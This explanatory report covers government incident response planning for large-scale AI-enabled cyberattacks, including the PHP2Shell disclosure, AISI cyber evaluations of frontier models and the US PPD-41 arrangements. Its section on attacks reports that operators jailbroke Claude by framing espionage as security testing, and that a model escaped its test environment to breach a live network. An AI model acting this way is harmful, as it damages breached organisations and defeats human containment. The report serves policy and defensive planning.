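# Government incident response planning for large-scale AI-enabled cyber threats

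## What does responding to a large-scale cyberattack involve?

Incident response means detecting an attack on computer systems, containing it, recovering from it and learning from it. Every organisation that depends on computers has to do some of this for its own network. A government has to do it for its ministries, but people also expect the state to act when an attack threatens the electricity supply, or thousands of businesses in the same week. Government incident response planning means deciding in advance how the state will respond to such attacks. This planning has become more urgent because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws faster than many organisations can fix them.

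A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. If no fix exists when attackers or researchers find the flaw, it is a zero-day. Researchers who find one usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and tell the public only once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Governments worry most about critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger safety, the economy or government itself, such as power, water, hospitals and banking.

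### The life of one flaw

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, estimates that about 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws soon known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how both were discovered.

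The flaw with the longer history could occur when PHP ran out of memory. If a web request hit the memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. On one common type of server with default settings, an attacker could use this to run their own code without logging in. A developer noticed the first signs in 2024 while fixing a different problem that outside auditors had reported. An attack seemed possible in theory, but nobody found a way to mount one, and other bugs looked more urgent.

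The repair then stalled and restarted for months because the security team worked by consensus and could not agree on which of several fixes to use. Each fix had a drawback: some would have broken existing programs, some would have created new ways to take servers offline, and some would have forced the developers of many add-ons to rewrite their code. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

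That changed on 11 August 2026, when Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, privately reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported the cause the same day, and another firm, Wiz, reported a further line of attack later that month. When several defenders find the same flaw within a fortnight, it is prudent to assume that attackers can find it too.

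Even so, the patch took another 71 days. Part of that time went to engineering, because the faulty pattern could occur in many places and missing one would have meant a second release. Part went to distribution, as a member of the Foundation's security staff told Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install packages that Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributors make from it, and further suppliers build on those packages. Distributors needed the patch early and in confidence so that their users could update as soon as the vulnerabilities became public. The team also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare, whose filters could protect sites that were slow to update. Involving each additional party helps deliver the fix faster but makes a leak more likely.

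The Foundation says the flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release. On 20 October, their catalogue numbers began to circulate online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that the Foundation brought the release forward by a day. One distributor, Chainguard, then published repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time. An early patch is dangerous because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the flaw and build an exploit. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon had already detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release. It is unclear whether that attacker learned of the flaws through a leak or found them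 independently.

A patch protects only the systems on which it is installed. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell that it had arrived. Meanwhile, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions that the PHP project no longer fixes. Not all of those systems were necessarily vulnerable, but the security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable ones might never receive a patch.

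*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attempts to exploit the flaws began shortly after the patches came out. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October one laboratory's monitoring network had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. It adds that a researcher had captured 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, though in a set-up that deliberately favoured the attacker. On that date the outlet knew of no confirmed victim. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls.

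There were victims, but not in large numbers. Whittaker judged at the end of October that the world had largely averted mass website hacks, and in December Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The record does not settle this, because one would expect a quiet outcome if the rush to patch worked, but also if the flaw was hard to exploit reliably on ordinary servers. One security firm told reporters that it had built an exploit that worked on standard configurations and had kept it private, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

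With PHP, defenders lost most of their time between suspecting a problem and repairing it. With cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies use to manage websites, the delay came earlier. Attackers exploited a cPanel flaw for 64 days before the public advisory of 28 April 2026. *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (webhosting.today, 2026) cites an industry source who claimed that the maker had received a report two weeks before the advisory and had at first answered that nothing was wrong. With WordPress, the website software, defenders had little time to install the fix. Its developers shipped an emergency patch on 17 July 2026, and attackers were using the flaw roughly 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). An organisation that needs a meeting to approve an emergency update will not install it that quickly.

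A late patch closes the hole but does not remove an intruder who has already come through it. Anyone who ran an exposed cPanel server during those 64 days had to install the update and then look for signs of a break-in, at which point the work became incident response.

### The stages of incident response

The standard description of incident response comes from Special Publication 800-61, a guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. The guide takes its definition of an incident from federal law, which describes an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security rules. The word "imminently" suggests that an organisation may have an incident before anyone has broken in, for instance when a working exploit is circulating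 and its servers are still unpatched.

Revision 2 of the guide, from 2012, set out four phases. Suppose a hospital is hit by ransomware, software that locks files until the owner pays. In the preparation phase, long before the attack, the hospital makes backups and decides who is on call. Detection and analysis begins when a nurse cannot open patient records, and the technical staff then work out why. During containment, eradication and recovery, staff disconnect infected machines from the network, remove the malicious software and restore the records from backup. In the last phase, post-incident activity, the hospital asks how the intruder got in and changes its preparations, which restarts the cycle.

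NIST replaced this scheme in April 2025 with Revision 3. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and an organisation usually recovered within a day or two. A separate team could handle each one and write up the lessons afterwards. Incidents are now frequent, do far more damage and can take weeks or months to recover from, so lessons written up only at the end come too late. The new edition therefore spreads incident response over the six functions of NIST's general framework for managing cybersecurity risk.

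| Phase in Revision 2 (2012) | Functions in Revision 3 (2025) |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern (set policy and responsibilities), Identify (know your systems and risks), Protect (use safeguards) |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, plus the improvement part of Identify |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond and Recover, plus the improvement part of Identify |
| Post-incident activity | The improvement part of Identify |

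The main change is that Improvement appears in three of the four rows, so an organisation is supposed to learn while the incident is still going on. The new edition also leaves out most of the old technical instructions, because the details change too quickly for a fixed document. The remaining guidance is mostly organisational. Nelson and colleagues want the policy to name which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment and to include guidelines for ranking incidents, and they want procedures ready for the most common types of incident. Operators who spent 21 October finding out whether they ran PHP were still doing Identify work when they already needed its results.

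### What changes when a government responds

NIST wrote its guide for a single organisation that knows roughly what it owns and can order its staff to switch off a server. The guide applies largely unchanged to individual organisations within a government. Responding to a national attack is a different kind of task because private firms own most of the systems it would hit, and the state usually cannot log in to them or switch them off.

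The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix vulnerable systems, but its orders do not bind private companies. When attackers were exploiting zero-days in Cisco firewalls, CISA issued an emergency directive that required those agencies to find and deal with the affected devices. It "urges" everyone else to do the same. The Record's *Federal agencies must patch cPanel bug by Sunday, CISA says* reports that federal agencies had five days, until 3 May, to patch after the cPanel advisory. That order did not apply to the private hosting companies that run cPanel for millions of websites.

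A government also has duties that no company has. It must decide which victims to help first, and it must investigate the attacker. The investigation can conflict with recovery, because investigators want an infected machine left as it is, while its owner wants it wiped and working. If the evidence points abroad, as in the breach that Corvin describes, the government must decide whether to accuse another state and how to respond.

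A government must also inform the public, often before the facts are confirmed. On 23 October the research group Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, but two days later it withdrew the statement because it could not confirm how the intruder had got in. A minister who had blamed a foreign power based on that statement would have had more trouble retracting the accusation than a security company has correcting a blog post.

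A national cyber emergency can be one severe incident or hundreds of moderate ones at once, and the two need different responses. Most people picture the severe incident, such as an intruder inside a power company's control systems. Responding to it takes a few specialists who know the equipment, weeks of investigation, and close contact between the victim and the state. When hundreds of moderate incidents happen at once, a dental practice might lose its booking system, a council might be unable to pay its suppliers, and a haulage firm might stand still for three days. No single one would deserve a minister's attention, but the total harm is large and responders don't have enough time to help every victim. Many organisations also plan to call in outside specialists, which is sensible for each of them alone. If they have all hired the same few firms, those firms will be unable to help them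 all at once.

### Fifteen requests, then two hundred

If a national team can help 20 organisations a week and 15 ask in an ordinary week, it can help them all, and the order hardly matters. But if a flaw in a widely used program becomes public and 200 organisations ask in one week, the team can help only 20 of them that week. Helping all 200 would take ten weeks, even if no one else asked, and by then the attackers would have finished attacking the organisations at the end of the list.

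Suppose ten of the 200 are hospitals and water utilities. If the team takes requests in order of arrival, and those ten are scattered at random through the queue, on average one of them gets help in the first week. If the team puts essential services first, it can help all ten that week and has ten places left for others.

Other rules are defensible. The team could start with a hosting company, because one repair there might protect thousands of customers. It could favour the organisations least able to help themselves, or pass over those whose data the attacker has already taken and concentrate on those it can still protect. Help would go to different organisations under each rule, and without a plan, whoever answers the phone has to choose between them under pressure from the best-connected callers.

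CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, as summarised in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, ranks vulnerabilities by four tests: whether the system is exposed, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. This ranking helps an agency decide which flaw to fix first, but an overloaded response team has to decide which victims to help first, which is a more political choice.

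A government can also handle the requests faster by borrowing staff and publishing a guide. A permanent team large enough for 200 requests would be more than 90% idle in an ordinary week, which no treasury will pay for. Doubling the team's capacity with borrowed staff cuts the ten weeks to five. If a clear written guide lets 120 of the 200 requesters cope on their own, the remaining 80 take four weeks, or two with the larger team. But somebody has to write the guide, vet the extra staff and sign their contracts before the flaw appears.

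A plan therefore has to settle in advance who decides, with what authority, and with what resources. PHP's security team had capable people and several workable fixes, but it had no way to choose between them while its members disagreed, and it has since begun to move to majority decisions. A government in the same position would be deciding which hospitals to prioritize. Authority is a harder problem for a state than for a company, because a decision to disconnect a private firm's network is of little use if no law permits it, and a legislature cannot pass one in ninety minutes.

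The PHP developers could drop their other work in August because the Foundation was already paying them full time. Planning looks cheap by comparison. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements in AI security. Frameworks and playbooks for incident response ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Those playbooks concern incidents in AI systems, so the ranking applies only loosely to national emergencies. A playbook also adds no responders, so the team in the example would still reach only 20 organisations in the first week, though it would know which ones to choose.

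## What has AI changed about cyberattacks?

AI has made cyberattacks faster and cheaper, and by late 2026 it had probably also made them more common. There is much less evidence that attackers are using it to do anything new, but in laboratory tests the best models now do more than anyone has documented in a real attack. Governments need to follow reports of real attacks to understand what responders face now, and test results to get some idea of what they may face in a year.

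### What AI models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured their hacking ability since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Its harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a long attack from beginning to end.

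In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

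The Last Ones was an easy target. It had no human defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The designers had also built in a route to the end, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access. The test could not show how the model would perform against good defences.

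Small differences between scores mean little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in a later comparison on expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI first reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so that model's two scores differ by over four points, which is more than the gap between the two models.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

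AISI warns against treating this curve as a forecast. It rests on few models, and only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how good the best models are. A later version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten.

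The institute responded by building harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of them. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median time of 15.4 hours, about three times the figure in Constantin's title, and a cost of $168 per run.

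Zorz also lists the institute's caveats. The testers had disabled the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work. Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching or responding to the alerts. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. A well-staffed security team might have stopped the attack during those 15 hours, but many organisations don't have one.

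Few attackers can get OpenAI's best model with its safeguards off. They can more easily get an open-weight model. Anyone can download its parameters, so its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce limits on its use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with the best closed models and found that the Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

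In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot, was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models. When asked to write exploits for 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the leading models did so for about 20 flaws on average. But it did complete The Last Ones once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview first did, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

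If the lag of four to seven months holds, a freely available model could match the Zero Energy result by mid-2027. However, AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps. A government that takes a year to write a plan should still assume that attackers will have models close to today's best by the time the plan is ready.

### What attackers have done with AI

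It is often hard to tell whether an attacker used AI, because a victim can see commands arriving on its network but not whether a person or an AI chose them. The best evidence comes from AI developers, who keep records when attackers use their services. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no such record, so investigators have to look for traces of known tools or infer automation from the speed of the attack.

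The best-documented espionage case is a campaign that Anthropic detected on its own service in mid-September 2025 and reported that November. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By Anthropic's account, the group used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. The operators got Claude to do this by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Some of its results were wrong, such as login details that did not work, so people had to check them.

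The use of AI in this case is well established because Anthropic could see how the model was being used. The 80% to 90% figure and the link to China are less certain because they rest mainly on Anthropic's own account, and it published few technical details that outsiders could check.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds two cases from the following summer. In July an AI model escaped its test environment, found unknown flaws and broke into another organisation's live network. In August suspected Chinese hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. AI was clearly involved in the July case, but that case began as a test. The evidence for the August case is limited to reports about suspects. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments, so it has an interest in presenting such cases as alarming. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber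 attackers much more than defenders* (2026) describes several such test accidents over the summer, involving models from four developers. In most of them the model got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

For most of the autumn, officials were still predicting a wave of AI-assisted attacks. Martin's 22 September article notes that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not observed exploitation rising in step with the discovery of flaws.

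Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC warned that AI-assisted attacks had begun to rise in September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is hard to reconcile fully with the earlier statement. Perhaps the increase was small at first, or the agency needed several weeks to recognise a pattern in separate incidents.

The attackers were using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs let an AI model run hacking tools, read the results and choose the next step. Their makers built them to help organisations test their own defences. The NCSC named six, and Artex was getting the most attention. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks knocked systems offline, and others gave intruders access they could use later. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking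 rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security companies were tracking the same increase.

The evidence that AI was used in these incidents is fairly strong, because the NCSC works directly with victims and could identify particular programs. The size of the increase is less clear, since "a marked rise" is a judgement rather than a count. The FBI had issued its own alert about Artex in mid-November. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* reports that attackers were using the tool to break into networks in under three hours.

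Japan has figures for the rise in breaches, but weaker evidence that AI was involved. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52. Nippon.com reported in November that many of these breaches were thought to involve AI, but this is a suspicion rather than a finding for each case. The PHP emergency probably does not explain the surge, because the earliest known attempt to exploit those flaws came on 17 October, a day after the period ended.

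On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported. The warning should be taken seriously because the FBI investigates such attacks. But "AI-enabled" could mean anything from a better-written phishing email to a fully automated break-in.

The most prominent victims were in Washington. *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) reported on 25 November that attackers had hit systems at the Treasury, the CIA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials did not describe the incidents as part of a wider attack. By early December they thought hackers affiliated with China had most likely carried out the CIA and FBI breaches, according to *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (PYMNTS, 2026). *China-linked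 hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report in which officials tied Artex to both breaches.

The evidence is weaker than that headline suggests. Pavithran's *US agency breaches raise alarm* describes the use of AI as suspected, and officials say only that China was likely responsible. The evidence is weaker still for the Treasury breach, because the officials' statements about China and Artex concerned the CIA and the FBI. The Treasury breach happened within hours of another breach, but the timing does not show that the same people were responsible or that they used AI.

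### Does it matter if the attacks are nothing new?

The NCSC is the best source for a sceptical view of these changes. In the warning that announced the rise, it said attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and the AI agents were using tools already available to a typical attacker. It also said good security practice would have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though the agency thinks future ones may be stealthier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

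The NCSC's finding is good news for organisations that keep their systems up to date, but it is less reassuring for a government, which also has to deal with those that do not. The finding concerns what good practice could prevent, and many victims do not follow good practice. As the PHP emergency showed, a large share of vulnerable systems may never receive an available patch.

An increase in the number of attacks can cause more damage even if the attacks are no more sophisticated and the defences no weaker. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a month and defences stop 99% of them, so 100 succeed. If cheap AI tools raise the number of attempts to 100,000, then 1,000 succeed. Defenders would have to stop 99.9% to get back to 100. In practice, a well-run bank might stop all the new attempts, while most of the extra break-ins would hit small firms, councils and clinics, which are also the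 most likely to need outside help.

Cheap attacks can also make smaller targets worth attacking. A skilled intruder who needs several days for each target will choose targets valuable enough to justify the effort. An automated attack that costs a few hundred dollars and needs little attention can be profitable against a business once too small to bother with.

Responding to attacks has not become easier to the same degree. Somebody still has to find out what the intruder touched, rebuild the machines and talk to the owner. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports that the NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, or about eight a week. It classed 204 as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. If its caseload grew eightfold, as breach reports did in Japan, it would face about 66 incidents a week. This is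 an illustration, not a forecast, because the two counts measure different things. Still, no agency could absorb such an increase by working longer hours.

Speed makes the problem worse, because an intrusion that begins at two in the morning and takes less than three hours is over before most staff arrive. Automated defence is the obvious answer, but Martin reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, does not consider it mature enough to rely on yet. Defenders have more to lose from a mistake, since a hospital whose own AI crashes a server has caused the emergency it was trying to prevent, while an attacker whose AI crashes that server can move on to the next target.

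A week after calling the autumn attacks familiar, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The first message described criminals and spies using cheap models and well-known tools, while the second described a frontier model working without safeguards in a laboratory. Both can be true until attackers obtain models as good as those in the laboratory.

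### Three dangers that need different plans

"Large-scale AI-enabled attack" covers at least three situations. In a flood of ordinary attacks, unconnected criminals and spies break into many organisations at once, each in a slightly different way. In a shared-flaw emergency, one vulnerability in a widely used product exposes everyone who runs it. In coordinated sabotage, a single attacker disables services in several sectors, such as power, hospitals and payments, to harm a country.

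| Danger | What runs short | What a plan needs most | Seen by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of ordinary attacks | Responders' time | Rules on whom to help first, guides for self-help, extra staff | Yes, in an early form |
| Shared flaw | Time before attackers exploit it | A working fix and a way to get it to every user | Yes, though it is unclear how much attackers used AI |
| Coordinated sabotage | Working essential services | An order for restoring them, and someone with authority across sectors | No public evidence of an AI-enabled case |

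A plan for one of these can fail badly in another. In a shared-flaw emergency, one good repair helps millions of users, so the best engineers should work on the fix rather than visit individual victims. In a flood there is no single fix, and the same engineers would be more useful helping victims or writing instructions for them. After sabotage, one victim's recovery may depend on another's, which rarely happens in the other two. A water company may be unable to restart until the power is back, and the power company may need a telephone network that is also down.

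Sabotage is the least certain of the three. Better tools do not give a state a reason to attack another country's hospitals and risk retaliation. The known breaches of US agencies are also inconclusive, because breaking into a system is different from disabling it, and spies usually want it to keep working. Still, the ability to carry out sabotage is getting closer, as Cooling Tower showed for a simulated industrial system. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecast AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years.

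The three can also overlap. A hostile state could use a shared flaw to carry out sabotage, or hide a serious attack in a flood of minor ones. In the first hours they may look identical, because a national centre sees only an unusual number of calls. Its staff need to find out whether the victims run the same product, whether anyone is demanding money, and whether the failures are concentrated in essential services. They can do that only if victims report quickly and to the same place. If hospitals call the health ministry and power companies call their regulator, each office may treat its part as a local problem.

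## Who leads the response in the United States?

No single agency leads the response to a major cyberattack. Under a directive that President Barack Obama signed in July 2016, three agencies each lead one part of it, and a temporary group coordinates their work. MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response* quotes Lisa Monaco, then Obama's homeland security adviser, who hoped the directive would help answer a question she often heard from companies and citizens: "who do I call for help?" Victims still have several options. They may report to the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the regulator for their industry or the local office of another law enforcement agency. The first agency to hear of an attack must quickly tell the others.

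### Three jobs and three lead agencies

The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called PPD-41, sets out five principles. Government, companies and individuals share responsibility for cyber defence. The government matches its effort to the risk an incident poses. Responders protect the victim's private information and usually let the victim decide whom to tell. Federal agencies work together and with state and local governments. Responders should also help the victim recover quickly, but weigh this against investigators' need for evidence.

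The directive divides the work into "lines of effort" that run at the same time. In threat response, investigators collect evidence at the victim's site, work out who is responsible and look for ways to disrupt the attack. In asset response, technical staff help to repair the victim's systems and warn other organisations that have the same weakness. Intelligence support means gathering and analysing what the government knows about the threat.

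The FBI leads threat response on behalf of the Justice Department. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response through a centre that is now part of CISA, which Congress created in 2018. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, leads intelligence support through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center.

If ransomware shut down a large hospital, FBI agents would copy the infected disks and trace the ransom demand while CISA staff helped rebuild the network. Intelligence analysts would check whether a foreign government was involved. The hospital's managers would handle everything else, including communication with patients, because the government normally leaves private victims to manage their own affairs.

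The Department of Health and Human Services would also take part. Under the Obama administration's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), each sector of critical infrastructure has a responsible federal agency, which joins the response when an incident threatens that sector. The Department of Energy covers power, the Treasury covers finance and the Environmental Protection Agency covers water.

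Different rules apply to the government's own networks. The Secretary of Defense manages incidents on military networks, and the Director of National Intelligence manages those on intelligence agencies' networks. Each civilian agency decides when to restart its own systems, even if a shutdown is disrupting other agencies or public services. The lead agencies and the White House budget office can only send it a written recommendation.

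### When a coordination group forms

Most cyber incidents don't need these arrangements, which apply only to significant ones. PPD-41 defines a significant cyber incident as an incident, or a group of related incidents taken together, that is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

Agencies rate incidents on the six-level scale in CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016), which the Department of Homeland Security wrote before CISA existed. Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant.

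| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or inconsequential |
| 1 (low) | Green | Unlikely to affect safety, security, the economy or other national interests |
| 2 (medium) | Yellow | May affect them |
| 3 (high) | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them |
| 4 (severe) | Red | Likely to have a significant impact on them |
| 5 (emergency) | Black | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the security of the national government or American lives |

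The wording can be confusing because a level 3 incident is already "significant", but only level 4 involves a "significant impact". The scale for physical disasters is also numbered in the opposite direction, so disaster level 1 corresponds to cyber level 5. If a cyberattack caused a long blackout, disaster officials and cyber officials could both say "level 1" and mean opposite things.

The government can set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a significant incident. Senior White House officials can order one, or any two of the agencies that regularly deal with such incidents can request one. The government must form one if a significant incident hits infrastructure operators listed as ones where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects.

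The group brings together the three lead agencies and any sector agency whose sector is at risk. States, foreign partners and companies may also join, though participation is voluntary for companies. Members agree on shared objectives, divide up tasks and try to give the public consistent information. Each agency keeps control of its staff and equipment unless its head agrees otherwise. If members cannot agree, the dispute goes to the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee of senior officials from across government, and from there to the National Security Council.

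### A plan from 2016 and an unfinished update

PPD-41 also ordered the Department of Homeland Security to write the 2016 plan. The plan explains who does what, but it isn't an operational plan and contains no instructions for any particular kind of attack. Companies, states and sector agencies are supposed to write their own detailed plans that fit it.

The centre that was to lead asset response has since become part of CISA. In January 2021 Congress created a National Cyber Director in the White House, whose duties include leading planning for responses to major attacks. CISA (2024) released a draft update of the plan on 16 December 2024 and extended the deadline for comments to 14 February 2025. CISA said the draft reflected legal and policy changes, was easier to use and set a predictable cycle for future updates. CISA officials told The Record that the new version was still a general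 outline, not a strict instruction manual.

The government does not appear to have adopted the draft update. After a run of outages and attacks in November 2026, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) still described it as a draft, 21 months after comments closed. The delay by itself does limited damage, because the draft keeps the same division of labour between the FBI, CISA and the intelligence officials, and PPD-41 already assigns the lead agencies. But a state official who looks up the existing plan during an emergency will find offices listed that have since moved or changed, and nothing about AI.

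### SolarWinds and Exchange

The Obama administration formed coordination groups several times. The first Trump administration formed none until 15 December 2020, when the White House announced one for the SolarWinds breach. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, which about 18,000 customers had installed. The FBI, CISA and ODNI ran the group with support from the National Security Agency. On 5 January 2021 the group said the hackers were probably Russian and that it had so far found fewer than ten federal agencies where they had gone beyond the initial infection. PPD-41 suits this kind of emergency well because there was one attacker, there were few high-priority victims, and the investigation took months.

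The second case involved far more victims. Hackers were already using flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to break into tens of thousands of servers when Microsoft issued patches in March 2021. Many of the servers belonged to small organisations without security staff. The White House formed a second group while the first was still at work and, for the first time, invited private companies to take part. Microsoft also released a tool that let small organisations apply a temporary fix with one click. Microsoft was probably the most useful member of the group, because it could reach all the victims at once and no federal agency could have visited so many.

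The White House stood down both groups on 19 April 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the two responses in January 2022. Agencies told it that a central forum and the involvement of companies had helped, but that sharing information among themselves was often slow and difficult. They also said that uneven record-keeping at the affected agencies had limited the available evidence. The agencies were judging their own work, so their praise deserves some caution and their complaints are more believable.

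Both groups worked over weeks and months. An intrusion with a tool like Artex can be over within hours, so a coordination group will usually arrive too late to stop it. The group can still help spread a fix, link separate cases and decide where scarce experts should go next.

### What happens with many incidents at once?

The 2021 cases showed that the government could run two groups at once. Running more would be harder because the 2016 plan makes each group specific to one incident. If six unrelated attacks, each in a different sector, reached level 3 in the same week, the three lead agencies alone would have to fill 18 seats across six groups. The annex to PPD-41 requires each agency to identify one trained senior executive to oversee its part in a group, so in the worst case three people would have to cover all 18 seats.

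The White House would more likely put all six incidents under one group. That would save meetings, but the group would have to choose between hospitals and banks when both needed the same experts. Its members cannot overrule one another, so every hard choice would go up to the same few White House officials.

A large number of ordinary attacks might not lead to a coordination group. Two hundred break-ins at clinics and councils could each rate level 1 or 2, and PPD-41 counts incidents together only if they are "related". Officials could argue that a shared tool makes them related, and only two agencies need to request a group. The directive therefore allows an early response, but someone has to notice the pattern and argue for a group.

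PPD-41 deals better with a shared flaw because its definition of a cyber incident includes a vulnerability that somebody could exploit, even if nobody has yet. The government could therefore have formed a group for the PHP flaws before the patch came out, if officials had judged the likely harm great enough to justify the added risk of a leak.

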